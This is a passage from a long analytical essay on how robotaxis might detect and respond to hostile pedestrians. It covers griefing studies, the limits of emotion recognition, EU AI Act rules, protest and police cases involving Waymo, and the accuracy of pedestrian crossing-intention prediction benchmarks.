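Much less research has tested countermeasures for driverless cars. Moore, Currano and colleagues (2020), in *Defense Against the Dark Cars*, recorded people tormenting a car that appeared to have no driver, although a hidden person was driving it. They call this behaviour, which ranged from playful to aggressive, "griefing", a term from online games for harassing other players. Because a human was driving, clumsy robotic driving cannot have been the cause, and the empty-looking seat or its novelty seems to have been enough to provoke people.

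Moore and colleagues propose design principles for dealing with griefing, but they describe these principles as speculative and meant to stimulate discussion. The principles are therefore much weaker evidence than the mall robot's escapes from real children. Moore and colleagues also cite a 2019 US patent application for a system to detect the "bullying" of autonomous vehicles. This shows that engineers were already interested in automatic recognition, but a patent application doesn't have to show that the system works on a street.

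It is hard for a car to act early because griefing varies so much. Stern's *Top 12 Ways People Could Prank a Fully Driverless Vehicle* reports that police in Chandler, Arizona, had recorded more than 20 attacks on Waymo's early test cars, including thrown rocks and a pointed gun. Someone who steps into the road as a joke may look the same as someone who does it to trap a passenger for the first few seconds, when the car could most easily get away.

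A forecast based only on who is near the robot and for how long avoids this problem because it doesn't try to recognise hostility. In the invented model, four children who spend 30 seconds near the robot score 0.25 whether they are admiring it or planning to kick it. Nishiwaki and colleagues' angry robot didn't assess motive either. It reacted only to people standing in front of it, not to children following closely behind.

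Designers may be able to build a useful escape rule from cues like these, but they would have to fit a new one for each setting. A model made for groups of children would not suit a robotaxi. After hammering on the car for 30 seconds, the man at the bonnet would score 0.05, the lowest figure in the table, because he is alone and the model does not account for hammering.

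## The case for responding to acts and leaving motives to people

A car can detect that a man has hit its bonnet without estimating why. Some people think the software should only report the blow and leave a trained person to decide whether the man is ill, angry, protesting or trying to save a child. They argue that outward signs are weak evidence of what a person feels or wants, and that a company whose cars label strangers as threats is running a surveillance system, whether or not it meant to build one.

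### What an angry face shows

In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed the evidence for the common assumption that people scowl when angry, smile when happy, and so on. Angry people do scowl more often than chance, but only about 30% of the time. People also scowl when concentrating or confused. Expressions vary between cultures, and one person may show the same emotion differently in different situations.

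Such a weak signal makes it even harder to detect something rare. In the earlier invented example, 20 of the 10,000 people who approached stopped robotaxis were hostile. Suppose all 20 are angry, 30% of them scowl, and 5% of the harmless people also scowl. A scowl detector would flag 6 hostile people and 499 harmless ones, so about one alarm in 84 would be real. It would also miss any harasser who was laughing instead of scowling.

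Other researchers are more optimistic. In *Mapping the Passions* (2019), Alan Cowen and three colleagues argued that studies matching a few emotions to a few facial poses miss most of what people express, because voice, posture and gaze also carry information. Cowen and another group later used machine learning to analyse about six million videos from 144 countries, and found 16 facial expressions that tended to appear in similar situations around the world. Software that combined face, voice and posture would therefore probably do better than software that only detects scowls. But the video study linked expressions to situations, not to what people in the videos felt.

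Even perfect detection of anger would not reveal what the man at the bonnet wants. He may be furious because he has seen a child crawl under the car and nobody is listening to him, while someone planning to rob the passenger may be calm.

People also have trouble judging motives by watching. Years of behaviour screening at US airports produced little evidence that trained officers could pick out dangerous passengers this way. The case for leaving motives to people therefore has to rest on what else they can do, such as asking someone what is wrong and being held accountable for the decision. A language model with a speaker could ask questions too, so as models improve, the argument will depend more and more on accountability.

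### What the machine would report

Nobody has published a standard procedure for this, but with the man at the bonnet it might run as follows:

1. The software records the act, with the time, the place and its level of confidence: "adult struck front of vehicle twice, path ahead blocked, one passenger aboard". It leaves out words like "aggressive".
2. The car does whatever is safe regardless of motive, which here means staying still with the doors locked.
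3. The software sends the report and live video to a trained person, ahead of routine requests about double-parked vans.
4. That person talks to the passenger, and to the man through an outside speaker.
5. The person decides whether to call an ambulance, call the police, wait, or let the car leave. Before it moves, the software checks the space around the car and the person asks whether anyone could be underneath.

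The same report can have very different explanations:

| Reported act | Possible explanations | What the car does at once | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blow to a window | Attack, prank, psychotic episode, warning | Stays still and alerts staff | Whether to call police, an ambulance or neither |
| Path blocked for a minute | Harassment, protest, unloading, roadworks | Waits and looks for another route | Whether to speak to anyone |
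| Sensor covered | Vandalism, protest, a stray plastic bag | Stops if it cannot see well enough | Whether to send a roadside team |
| Person on the ground | Injury, drunkenness, protest, looking under the car | Stays still | Whether to call an ambulance |

Staff would need to hear as well as see. According to Waymo's privacy policy (2026), the cars' external microphones detect sirens, and the company has safeguards to limit how much human speech they pick up. Inside the car, it records audio only during calls with support staff or when a rider switches the microphones on. Limiting outside recording is a sensible protection for people walking past, but if the microphone filters out speech, staff might watch a man pointing under the car and never hear the word "child". A company could switch on an outside microphone only after the software had reported a blow, and announce that it had done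 so, which would record far less than listening all the time.

Software that responds only to acts still depends on some human judgement. Somebody has to choose which acts to list, and engineers have to decide how hard a knock must be to count as a blow. If the list included "loitering", the software would again be responding to suspicion about people's motives.

If the software waits for an act, the car may also lose its chance to leave early. The software can still report some early acts, such as a group following the car round two corners or spreading out across the road ahead. But if the group just stands at the kerb until the car stops, the software will have nothing to report until it is too late to leave.

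### Where the EU draws the line

The European Union's AI Act makes a similar distinction between acts and motives. It defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's "emotions or intentions" from biometric data, meaning data derived from their physical or behavioural characteristics. The Act's preamble excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. It also excludes the mere detection of obvious expressions, gestures or movements, unless the system uses them to infer emotions. So software that reported a man's raised arm and raised voice would probably fall outside the definition, while software that concluded from his posture and voice that he meant to attack would probably fall inside it.

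The Act bans software that infers emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical and safety reasons, but does not ban it on the street. A security robot that monitored the moods of warehouse staff could therefore break the rule, while a robotaxi watching pedestrians would not. In other settings, the Act classes emotion recognition as high-risk, which requires testing, record-keeping and human oversight. The operator must also tell people when the system is being used on them, except in lawful crime detection. It is hard to see how a robotaxi operator could inform everyone on a busy pavement.

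Other provisions matter more for protesters. The Act bans systems that use biometric data to deduce someone's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion or sexual orientation, so a car may not use a man's face or build to infer that he belongs to an anti-robot movement. The ban does not cover reading the slogan on his placard, because a placard is not biometric data. The Act also bans predicting, solely from a profile or personality traits, that a person will commit a crime, but this would not apply to a system that relied on a blow to the window.

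The EU regulates AI safety components in cars mainly through vehicle-approval law, and most of the AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply to them directly. A manufacturer could argue that a hostility detector that helps steer the car is such a component. The Act also has no force in San Francisco or Denver, where most of the incidents described here took place.

### Who decides, and how quickly

Gazetteer SF reports that Koopman prefers crisis specialists to ordinary support staff, and that the specialists would have full control of the car in an emergency. This would be a large change, because Waymo's staff can only advise the car. Koopman also thinks the industry is not ready for the questions this would raise, such as who is responsible if a specialist drives over somebody's foot.

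On an ordinary day, such a team could be quite small. Suppose that one ride in 1,000 produces a report serious enough for a specialist. At 400,000 rides a week, that makes 400 reports, or about 2.4 an hour. If each takes ten minutes on average, the team has about 24 minutes of work in every hour, a load of 0.4. A single specialist would be busy 40% of the time. If reports arrive at random, the chance that two specialists are both busy is

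a² ÷ (2 + a),

where a is the load, which comes to about 7%. With three on duty the chance falls below 1%. Keeping three people at their desks day and night takes 504 hours a week, or about 13 full-time jobs. Waymo already has about 70 remote assistance staff on duty at any time, so it could surely afford this.

The rate of one in 1,000 is invented, and real problems can hit many cars at once. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco stopped nearly 1,600 Waymo cars for at least two minutes each, and people had to move more than 60 of them by hand. If all 1,600 had needed a person for three minutes each, 70 staff would have taken more than an hour to get through them, and a team of three would have taken more than a day. A 911 dispatcher trying to reach the company spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Machine Herald (2026), a machine-written news site summarising TechCrunch. It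 also reports that a California law requires companies to respond to emergencies within 30 seconds from July 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that more than a hundred of Baidu's robotaxis froze at once in Wuhan in March 2026, trapping some riders for up to two hours.

A riot would increase the team's workload much as a power cut does, because dozens of cars could report being hit or blocked within minutes of one another. The company would have to keep extra trained staff on call or move its cars out of the area beforehand.

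Fulop and Watson already had support staff on the line, so a faster response would not have helped them. Specialists would have made a difference only if the company had authorised them to drive the car away once the attacker stepped clear.

### Protesters and the law

Protest is the hardest case for software meant to recognise hostility, because protesters often do exactly what harassers do. In July 2023 a San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel held a "Week of Cone", when it encouraged people to stop robotaxis by putting traffic cones on the cars' bonnets. "Hell no, we do not consent to this," the group said in a video. Cruise told Fortune (2023) that the cones had little effect on its fleet, but complained that obstructing its cars interfered with free rides for late-night workers and deliveries to people short of food, and could cause congestion.

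The car doesn't need any of this information. A cone on the bonnet stops it whether a campaigner, a drunk student or a road worker put it there, and somebody has to come and take it off. The roadside team only needs the report "Object on bonnet, view blocked". The label "hostile" wouldn't help them and would probably be wrong by the definition used here.

People went much further during the June 2025 protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles, spraying Waymo cars with slogans and setting them on fire downtown. L.A. Taco's *What Happens When a Waymo Gets Pulled Over in Los Angeles?* (2025) describes a burning, graffiti-covered Waymo as a symbol of the protests. Neuman reports that demonstrators were apparently angry that police could use the cars' video, although there is no evidence that they did. Setting fire to a car is hostile, but most people on the same streets were not burning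 anything, and a system that treated the whole crowd as hostile would have misjudged most of them.

Waymo pulled its cars out of downtown Los Angeles during the unrest. Keeping cars away from an area protects them without judging anyone there, so it appeals to people who distrust intent detection. It also leaves residents without taxis, including people trying to get home from the disturbance.

The Denver case is much smaller and harder to classify. In autumn 2026 a man repeatedly stopped a Toyota Corolla in front of Waymo cars, blocked them in with traffic cones, and threw eggs at them. Waymo counted at least 30 such incidents, and a company investigator reported seven to the police, according to Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026).

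Nobody knows why he does it. The Corolla belongs to a company that leases cars to drivers for Lyft, a ride-hailing firm that competes with Waymo. Tangermann (2026), in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, suggests that he may resent driverless cabs. That would make him a protester of sorts, but he might just enjoy throwing eggs. The suggestion that he resents the cabs is a guess based on a number plate.

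The district attorney's office said it did not believe the man egging Waymo's robotaxis in Denver had committed a crime, because there was no damage. Waymo disagrees. Stumpf reports in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that the company had to take cars out of service and pay up to $2,000 to clean them, which is at most $67 for each of the 30 incidents. Prosecutors are still collecting evidence of possible damage and looking for a legal way to make him stop. The San Francisco District Attorney charged Quinn with three counts of vandalism above $400 and one below. Those charges depend partly on what he damaged and how much it cost, which an investigator can establish without knowing why he did it.

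Prosecutors in Denver had video, a description of the man and his car, and weeks to consider the case, but they still could not decide whether he had broken the law. Software at the kerb would have a few seconds. It could report with some confidence that a man had put cones round the car and thrown eggs at it. If a passenger were inside, staff would know that he had trapped a person as well as a machine, and could respond straight away.

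Obstruction is not always unlawful, either. In the 2021 *Ziegler* case, the UK Supreme Court accepted that protesters who had lain down in a road leading to an arms fair could have a lawful excuse for blocking it. Parliament has since tightened the law on protest. Whether a blockade is lawful can depend on how long it lasts, where it is, and what other routes people have. A car stopped at the blockade cannot work most of that out, and its staff should not pretend to. They only have to decide how to get the passenger out safely.

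Reporting acts has a weakness here, because each egging looks trivial by itself and the pattern appears only when somebody connects 30 reports to the same man. To do that automatically, a company would have to recognise him or his car from one night to the next, which is the kind of tracking that civil-liberties advocates fear. In a case this minor, it is probably better for an investigator to connect the reports by hand, slowly and for a stated reason.

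### When the company calls the police

In the toy-gun case mentioned earlier, Waymo's staff were judging conduct inside one of its cars. On 6 July 2026 they told police in San Mateo, south of San Francisco, that two riders seemed drunk and were firing a gun from the window. KTVU's *Teens detained in San Mateo after drinking alcohol, shooting toy guns* (2026) reports that the staff described a black firearm that the riders passed back and forth and hid from passers-by, and said they had seen it recoil. About half a dozen officers surrounded the car. Several approached with guns drawn, according to a description of a police video in 404 Media's *Cops Say Waymo Snitched on Teens*. The riders were 15-year-old boys who had alcohol and a toy that shoots soft water beads.

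Most of what the staff reported was accurate. The boys were drinking and shooting from a moving car, and the toy did look like a gun. The mistake was the word "firearm", a conclusion that sounds like an observation. A more careful report would have said "black gun-shaped object, possibly a toy". Even that wording only helps if it reaches the officers. In Cleveland in 2014, a 911 caller said that the gun a boy was waving was "probably fake". The dispatcher did not pass this on, and a police officer shot and killed 12-year-old Tamir Rice, who had been holding a toy.

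In early September, two months after the San Mateo stop, Waymo pulled over one of its cars in San Francisco's Richmond District shortly before 4 am and alerted the emergency services. Police arrested a boy and a girl and this time recovered a real gun, an untraceable home-made rifle, according to *Waymo Calls Cops on Passengers With Assault Rifle* (Landymore, 2026). The company said it had detected a violation of its terms of service involving a firearm. *Pair of Juveniles Arrested After Waymo Reports 'AR-Style' Ghost Gun to SFPD* (Ruskin, 2026) reports that both face charges of illegal possession.

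Calling the police was defensible in both incidents. Staff who ignore an apparent rifle because the last one was a toy will eventually make a terrible mistake. San Mateo police called their own response "wholly appropriate", and released the boys to their parents while prosecutors considered the case. But neither incident required anyone to read a motive. Landymore notes that the intentions of the riders with the rifle remain unclear, and the police had grounds to stop the car anyway.

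It is less clear how the company came to be watching. The San Mateo police told Neuman that Waymo's systems had detected behaviour that triggered a safety response, but in other accounts staff noticed the shooting themselves. Ding (2026) reports in *Police detain 2 teens after a joy ride in a Waymo* that Waymo did not answer when asked how it had learned of the incident. Waymo's published policy allows support staff to view live video in "more urgent circumstances" and states that the company does not use facial recognition to identify people. Riders therefore know that someone may watch them, but they do not know what would prompt it.

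Irina Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, told Neuman that people think a car is private when no one else is in it. Alessandro Acquisti of MIT doubts that riders know how the company will use the recordings. He accepts that carriers may have a legal duty to report danger, but worries that companies could use that duty as a pretext for collecting everything. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, is more sympathetic to Waymo. He compares the cameras to a taxi driver glancing in the mirror and thinks some supervision makes sense.

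Schneier's comparison works reasonably well for riders. It fits people outside the car less well, because they haven't agreed to anything and a taxi driver doesn't keep a recording of every street he passes. Police in Los Angeles have used Waymo video of a hit-and-run. Waymo's privacy policy lets the company disclose personal data to comply with the law or to protect its own rights and property. In the first half of 2025, governments made nearly 290,000 requests for user data across all of Google's platforms, including Waymo, and Google disclosed some data in more than 80% of cases. Google does not say how many of the requests concerned Waymo.

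Storing labels would make the detector's mistakes more harmful. The hypothetical detector was wrong about nearly everyone it flagged. If the company shared those labels across its fleet, cars all over the city could avoid a man because of one misjudgment. The errors might also fall more heavily on some racial groups. A record that someone struck a window at ten past eleven is much easier to challenge than a label, because anyone with the video can check it.

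In the San Mateo stop, staff also deceived the boys by telling them the car was having trouble, so that police could get into position, as Stumpf reports in *Don't Get Too Rowdy In A Waymo, Kids*. The doors were not locked, and the trick may well have prevented a chase. But riders who have read about it may not believe staff the next time they report a fault. During an attack, staff need passengers to trust them when they say that help is coming and that it is safer to stay inside.

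## How well machines predict whether a pedestrian will cross

Driverless cars have to predict whether someone at the kerb is about to step into the road. Research on this problem is the most developed work on pedestrian intent, with public datasets, agreed tests and dozens of competing models. It gives a fair idea of how well camera footage can be used to predict what a stranger will do next.

In the standard task, software receives about half a second of video (16 frames) with a box marking one pedestrian. It must predict whether that person will start to cross between one and two seconds after the last frame. A car travelling at 30 miles an hour covers 13 to 27 metres in that time, so a correct early prediction can allow it to brake gently instead of making an emergency stop.

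### The clips and their labels

Most of the research uses two collections of video filmed through the windscreens of human-driven cars. JAAD (Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving) has 346 short clips from North America and Europe, in varied weather. PIE (Pedestrian Intention Estimation) is larger, with six hours of video and 1,842 labelled pedestrians, but it covers only Toronto in clear weather.

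Researchers usually report two scores for JAAD, one for each version of the dataset. "JAAD-beh" contains mostly people who are crossing or about to cross. "JAAD-all" adds 2,100 people who are visible but away from the road, and their behavior is easier to predict.

The usual tests label each pedestrian by what they did. *Multi-Context Fusion Transformer for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction in Urban Environments* (Li, Zhong and Müller, 2025) times each forecast from the frame where the person starts to cross or, if they never cross, from the last frame where the camera sees them. A woman who waits for the car to pass and then crosses behind it therefore counts as "not crossing", although she wanted to cross all along.

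Some datasets also try to capture whether pedestrians want to cross. For PIE, people watched clips and judged whether each pedestrian wanted to. In a newer dataset, PSI (Pedestrian Situated Intent), human drivers mark how a pedestrian's intention seems to change during the encounter and explain their reasons in their own words (Ashayer, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026, *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Prediction via Psychological Features and Transformer Fusion*). It is useful for a car to predict both the wish and the crossing. If the woman at the kerb wants to cross but is going to wait, the car can keep going, but if it slows down for some other reason, she may start to cross.

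The intention labels, however, come from observers, not from the pedestrians. A model trained on these labels predicts what observers think a pedestrian wants. Observers will mostly agree about someone waiting at a zebra crossing, but they might disagree a lot about a man standing in the road and shouting.

### From video to a probability

Models use some mixture of five inputs: the pedestrian's position, body pose and gaze, the surroundings, and the car's own speed. Position comes from a box around the pedestrian, which moves or grows from frame to frame as the person walks sideways or gets nearer. Many models also use body pose. *Adaptive Cross-Modal Fusion with Sparse Attention for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction* (Rahman, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the positions of 17 points on the skeleton. Gaze can help because many people look at a car before stepping out in front of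 it. The surroundings include traffic lights, lanes and marked crossings.

Landry and Akhloufi (2025), in *TrajFusionNet*, use only position, speed and the video images. Their model works as follows:

1. For each frame, the software records five numbers: four for the corners of the pedestrian's box and one for the car's speed.
2. A transformer, a type of neural network that weighs the parts of a sequence against one another, uses these numbers to forecast the box and the speed for the next 60 frames, or two seconds.
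3. The software joins the observed and forecast numbers into one sequence, marking each frame 0 if it is observed and 1 if it is forecast. A second transformer condenses the sequence into a summary.
4. Meanwhile, the software draws the observed boxes on the first video frame and the forecast boxes on the last one. It colours only two of the image's three colour channels, so that the pedestrian remains visible underneath. Two image networks then examine the pictures, which show where the forecast path lies in relation to the kerb, the crossing and other people.
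5. A few final layers combine the results and produce a score for "cross" and a score for "not cross", which convert into a probability.

All of this takes about 12 milliseconds on an ordinary graphics card. When Landry and Akhloufi removed the model's path forecast from the second transformer's input, accuracy on PIE fell from 92% to 89%.

Removing the car's speed lowered accuracy slightly more, to 88% on PIE. Li and colleagues found a larger effect with a different model, whose accuracy on PIE fell from 90% to 83% without the speed. Removing all information about the pedestrian's behaviour, such as walking, looking and gesturing, lowered that model's accuracy by only two points. On JAAD-beh, behaviour mattered more than speed.

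The car's speed can be a better predictor of whether a pedestrian will cross than the pedestrian's own behaviour. One reason is that people are more willing to step out in front of a car that is slowing down. Another is probably that a human was driving. If the driver had already noticed the pedestrian and begun to brake, the speed data include the driver's prediction, and the model can copy it.

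A driverless car gets no such help, because its speed depends on its own forecasts. If it slows because it forecasts that someone will cross, the lower speed will make its next forecast of a crossing more confident, whether or not the person has moved.

### How good the forecasts are

Researchers usually report three scores. Accuracy is the share of clips that the model gets right. F1 combines precision, P, which is the share of "will cross" forecasts that come true, with recall, R, which is another name for sensitivity:

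F1 = 2 × P × R ÷ (P + R).

On the PIE dataset, Landry and Akhloufi's model has a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.88, which gives an F1 of 0.86, a score that is high only when precision and recall are both high.

The third score, AUC ("area under the curve"), is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen pedestrian who crossed as more likely to cross than a randomly chosen one who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Unlike accuracy and F1, AUC doesn't depend on the cutoff above which the model's output counts as "cross".

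The table gives results for four recent models. One of them, from *ESIA* (Wu, Dang and colleagues, 2026), predicts for all the pedestrians in a scene together. Each cell shows accuracy, F1 and AUC, in that order.

| Model | JAAD-beh | JAAD-all | PIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landry and Akhloufi | 0.74, 0.82, 0.68 | 0.89, 0.72, 0.86 | 0.92, 0.86, 0.91 |
| Li and colleagues | 0.74, 0.80, 0.70 | 0.93, 0.84, 0.96 | 0.90, 0.82, 0.89 |
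| Wu and colleagues | 0.73, 0.79, 0.70 | 0.88, 0.72, 0.87 | 0.92, 0.87, 0.91 |
| Rahman and colleagues | 0.74, 0.83, 0.70 | 0.91, 0.76, 0.85 | 0.92, 0.83, 0.90 |
| Same answer every time | 0.63, 0.77, 0.50 | 0.83, 0, 0.50 | 0.71, 0, 0.50 |

The last row is for a program that ignores the video and always gives the commoner answer. Its scores depend on the share of clips that show a crossing, b, which can be worked out from a model's accuracy, A, together with its precision and recall:

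b = (1 − A) ÷ (1 − 2R + R ÷ P).

On JAAD-all, Landry and Akhloufi's model has an accuracy of 0.89, a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.82, which implies that the pedestrian crosses in about 17% of cases. A program that always answered "not cross" would therefore be right about 83% of the time, only six points below their model. Its F1 score would be zero, because it would never identify anyone who crossed.

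F1 can also make the models look better than they are. About 63% of the people in JAAD-beh cross, so always answering "cross" gives an F1 of 0.77, not far below the models' 0.79 to 0.83. AUC is the most informative score here, and it is only about 0.7. This means that, with people nowhere near the road excluded, the models rate a random crosser as more likely to cross than a random non-crosser about seven times in ten.

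The imbalance also affects training, because a model can reduce its errors by favouring the more common answer. To counter this, Rahman and colleagues weight each clip by M ÷ 2n, where M is the total number of clips and n is the number with the same label. If 17% of clips show a crossing, those clips get a weight of about 2.9 and the others about 0.6, so a missed crosser counts nearly five times as much as a false alarm.

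Results are most encouraging on the PIE dataset, where accuracy is 92%, compared with 71% for the program that never answers "cross". But progress on PIE has been slow. A 2022 model in Landry and Akhloufi's comparison matches theirs in accuracy, F1 and AUC, and the highest accuracy Li and colleagues list is 94%.

A recall of 0.88 means the model misses 12 of every 100 people who cross. A car makes a new forecast many times a second and can still brake when somebody steps off the kerb, so this is less alarming than it sounds. Robotaxis have lidar, more cameras and far more driving data than these models, so their forecasts are probably much better.

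In one PIE clip, a pedestrian stood almost still near a zebra crossing, then stepped out beside it after the car had stopped for other people. Landry and Akhloufi's model wrongly predicted "not cross". In a JAAD clip, it wrongly predicted "cross" for a man walking along the roadside, because the car was turning and he seemed to move across the picture. It also missed someone who came out of a shop in poor light and turned straight into the road. Wu and colleagues' model failed when traffic hid the pedestrian, the street was dim, or the pedestrian was far away.

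A man who attacks a robotaxi at night may well be partly hidden and poorly lit. The datasets for crossing prediction make the task easier by marking each pedestrian with a box. A real car has to detect the person first, and detectors are less reliable for some groups, such as children.

### Moving to another street

The scores in the table don't show whether a model trained in Toronto still works in Los Angeles, which a company would want to know. Rahman and colleagues, for example, trained and tested on JAAD and PIE separately, so each score measures performance on new clips from the same collection.

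In *Assessing Cross-dataset Generalization of Pedestrian Crossing Predictors* (2022), Gesnouin and colleagues trained models on one dataset and tested them on another. The leading models of the time generalised poorly, even when they had done well on the dataset they were trained on. Newer models may generalise better, but a good score on the PIE dataset is no evidence that they do.

Ashayer and colleagues' model did worse on the second version of the PSI dataset than on the first. On the first version, which has 110 videos, it was right for 88% of the test cases, with an F1 of 0.90 and an AUC of 0.94. The second version has 204 videos and uses the same system of labels. After training on that version, the model had an accuracy of 73%, an F1 of 0.78 and an AUC of 0.79. More training material would normally help, so the added videos are probably much more varied or harder to judge.

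Even the higher score may partly reflect the judgement of human observers who had already worked out what the pedestrian was doing. The model's inputs include features and summaries taken from the observers' written explanations, which a car on the road would not have. When Ashayer and colleagues removed the inputs covering the traffic situation, which include this summarised text, F1 on the first version fell from 0.90 to 0.75. Removing the gaze and hesitation inputs reduced it only to 0.88.

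### Asking a vision-language model

Vision-language models learn from a wide range of images and text, so they might work better on unfamiliar streets. Azarmi, Rezaei and Wang (2025), in *Pedestrian Intention Prediction via Vision-Language Foundation Models*, gave several of them 16 frames with a red box around the pedestrian and asked for a forecast 16 frames ahead. That is about half a second, shorter than in the standard task.

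They made the instructions more detailed in stages and used another model to reword them. With the best wording at each stage, GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, had the following accuracy on clips set aside for tuning:

| Information in the instructions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 54% |
| Adding posture, limbs and direction of the body | 62% |
| Adding the car's speed as a number | 64% |
| Describing the car's motion in words instead | 70% |
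| Describing how its speed changed over time | 72% |

Azarmi and colleagues put the gain from speed and time cues at up to 19.8% in their abstract and 12.5% in their conclusion, while the table shows a rise of ten percentage points, from 62% to 72%. All three figures support the view that the car's speed alone helps little, but that a model does much better when it is given the car's drop from one speed to another. The earlier worry applies here too, since a human driver may have slowed because of the pedestrian.

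On the final test clips, GPT-4V was right 74% of the time on JAAD and 81% on PIE. The best specialised model in the comparison reached 91% on PIE. On FU-PIP, a third dataset of busy junctions, GPT-4V scored 74% against 73% for the best specialised model, a difference of about one clip in a test of only 94. Two of the older specialised models fell from 87% and 89% on PIE to 62% and 64% on FU-PIP, which again shows how much a score depends on the streets in the test.

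Words such as "posture" and "crosswalk" in the instructions improved the forecasts, while "desire", "feel" and "tendency" made them worse. This only loosely supports having machines report visible acts, because the correct answer was whether the person crossed, so asking what the person desired was partly the wrong question.

For the *DRAMA-X* benchmark, Godbole, Gao and Tu (2025) labelled the "intent" of each pedestrian and cyclist in 5,686 risky scenes filmed in Tokyo. Their software followed each person through the video, subtracted the camera's movement, and recorded whether the person was moving left, right or neither, and whether they were moving towards the car, away from it or neither. Combining the two gives nine possible labels instead of a yes or no, but all nine describe motion. The label "Moves towards ego vehicle", meaning the car with the camera, could apply to an attacker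 or to someone running for a bus.

The vision-language models did badly. The best, Qwen2.5, averaged only 17% accuracy across the two directions, mainly because it often failed to locate the people. When Godbole and colleagues supplied the correct boxes around them, it reached 42%, compared with 33% for random guessing among the three options. The models received a single still image, which makes direction of travel hard to judge. They and GPT-4V are also old by current standards, and newer models would very probably do better on both tests.

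DRAMA-X also tests whether models can tell risky scenes from safe ones, and 97% of its scenes are risky. Qwen2.5 had an F1 of 95%, but a program that called every scene risky would have an F1 of about 98%. Qwen2.5's balanced accuracy, which averages its accuracy on risky scenes with its accuracy on safe ones, was 49%, about the same as random guessing. A hostility detector tested mostly on footage of attacks could likewise have a high F1 even if it couldn't tell hostile people from harmless ones.

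### People who step out to stop the car

Crossing labels assume a person who wants to get to the other side of the road. Someone who steps out to stop a car enters the road without wanting to cross it, which creates an unusual mismatch between the labels for intention and action. The same is true of a protester who sits down in the road and a bystander who runs out because a child is under the car.

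The labels that Li and colleagues list from the JAAD and PIE datasets include none for obstruction, threat or distress. The behaviour labels record whether the pedestrian is walking, looking at the car or gesturing, which way they are moving and, in JAAD, whether they nod. The named gestures are greeting, yielding and giving right of way, so a man beating on the bonnet with his palms would presumably go under "other". The remaining labels describe the road.

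PSI's free-text explanations could mention that a pedestrian looks drunk or angry, but the models' task is to predict crossing. The risk label in DRAMA-X marks a dangerous scene but doesn't show whether anyone means harm.

*What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (Huang, Berrio and colleagues, 2025) reviews 78 datasets of street scenes. It treats predicting pedestrians' intentions and classifying crimes in traffic as separate tasks, each with its own datasets. It also lists recognising criminals and recognising suspicious vehicles as tasks, but names no typical dataset for either. A team that wanted to train a car to recognise attackers would probably have to collect many of the examples itself.

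Crossing models may also be slow to predict that someone will step out to stop a car, because they learn from people who are trying not to get hit. Wu and colleagues' model, for example, gives each possible answer a penalty and chooses the combination with the lowest total penalty for the whole scene. The penalty depends partly on the pedestrian's own appearance and movement, partly on whether nearby pedestrians seem to be doing the same thing, and partly on whether the surroundings and the car's speed make crossing feasible.

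Suppose a man is alone at the kerb. His movement suggests a 60% chance that he will cross, but the car is coming fast and the surroundings suggest only 10%. These probabilities are invented, but the weights below are the ones Wu and colleagues use for JAAD, including a penalty of 0.3 for an answer that contradicts the surroundings. The costs are

cross: 5.3 × (−ln 0.6) + 2.5 × (−ln 0.1) + 0.3 ≈ 8.8

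not cross: 5.3 × (−ln 0.4) + 2.5 × (−ln 0.9) ≈ 5.1.

The model predicts that the man will not cross. His movement would have to suggest about a 75% chance of crossing before the prediction changed. This is sensible for ordinary pedestrians, since few people walk out in front of a fast car. But if the man means to stop the car, the model still treats the danger as evidence that he will stay on the pavement. The car can brake once he moves, but it may have a second less warning.

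Crossing prediction can still help identify hostile people indirectly. If the model predicts that a man will be across the road in four seconds, but he is still in front of the car after twenty, the software can flag this as unusual without a label for hostility.

Some models can also flag scenes they are likely to misjudge. Ashayer and colleagues measure how far each case lies from the training data and have the model withhold its prediction when the distance is large. When it withheld predictions for the most doubtful fifth of cases, its accuracy on the rest rose by 4.7 percentage points on the first version of PSI and 4.4 on the second. A car could respond to such a case by slowing down or alerting staff to check the scene.

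But a large distance may have nothing to do with danger. In one example, a woman on a marked crossing in front of a stopped car had a distance of about 11. Another scene had a distance of about 2,330, apparently because it contained 16 people and vehicles and the written explanation was missing. A man hammering on the bonnet and a bystander lying in the road to look under the car might both have large distances too.

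## Whether hostility can be told from movement and appearance

Crossing models have no label for an attack, so their scores don't show whether software could identify an attacker. The best available benchmark is how well people do it. Operators in town-centre control rooms do much the same job as a hostility detector would, watching silent video of strangers and trying to spot trouble before it starts.

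### People watching security footage

In the usual experiment, psychologists cut a real recording just before something happens and ask viewers what comes next. For *What happens next?* (2004), Troscianko, Holmes and colleagues showed 100 British street scenes to 50 professional observers and 50 inexperienced people. Eighteen scenes led to a fight or vandalism. Another 18 looked as similar as possible to these but led to no crime, and the remaining 64 showed various ordinary situations. Viewers rated each scene on a six-point scale.

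*Predicting criminal incidents on the basis of non-verbal behaviour*, by Crundall and Eyre-Jackson, reports that on the 36 matched scenes the professionals were right 69.5% of the time and the novices 72%, compared with 50% for guessing. So people can foresee some violence from silent video, mainly from gestures and body position, but years in a control room did not make these professionals better at it.

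Crundall and Eyre-Jackson ran a similar experiment with 30 police officers and 30 members of the public. Participants watched ten clips that stopped just before an assault, a theft or criminal damage, and ten similar clips with no crime. They correctly identified about 73% of the crime clips but mistook about 35% of the harmless clips for crime clips.

Psychologists often combine the two rates into one score, called d′ ("d-prime"), which measures how well someone tells two kinds of case apart, however ready they are to raise an alarm:

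d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

Here z turns a percentage into a distance along a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Someone who guesses scores 0. The average rates in this experiment give 0.61 − (−0.39), or about 1.0. The invented detector from earlier sections would score about 2.9, far better than these viewers, even though it raises 28 false alarms for every correct one.

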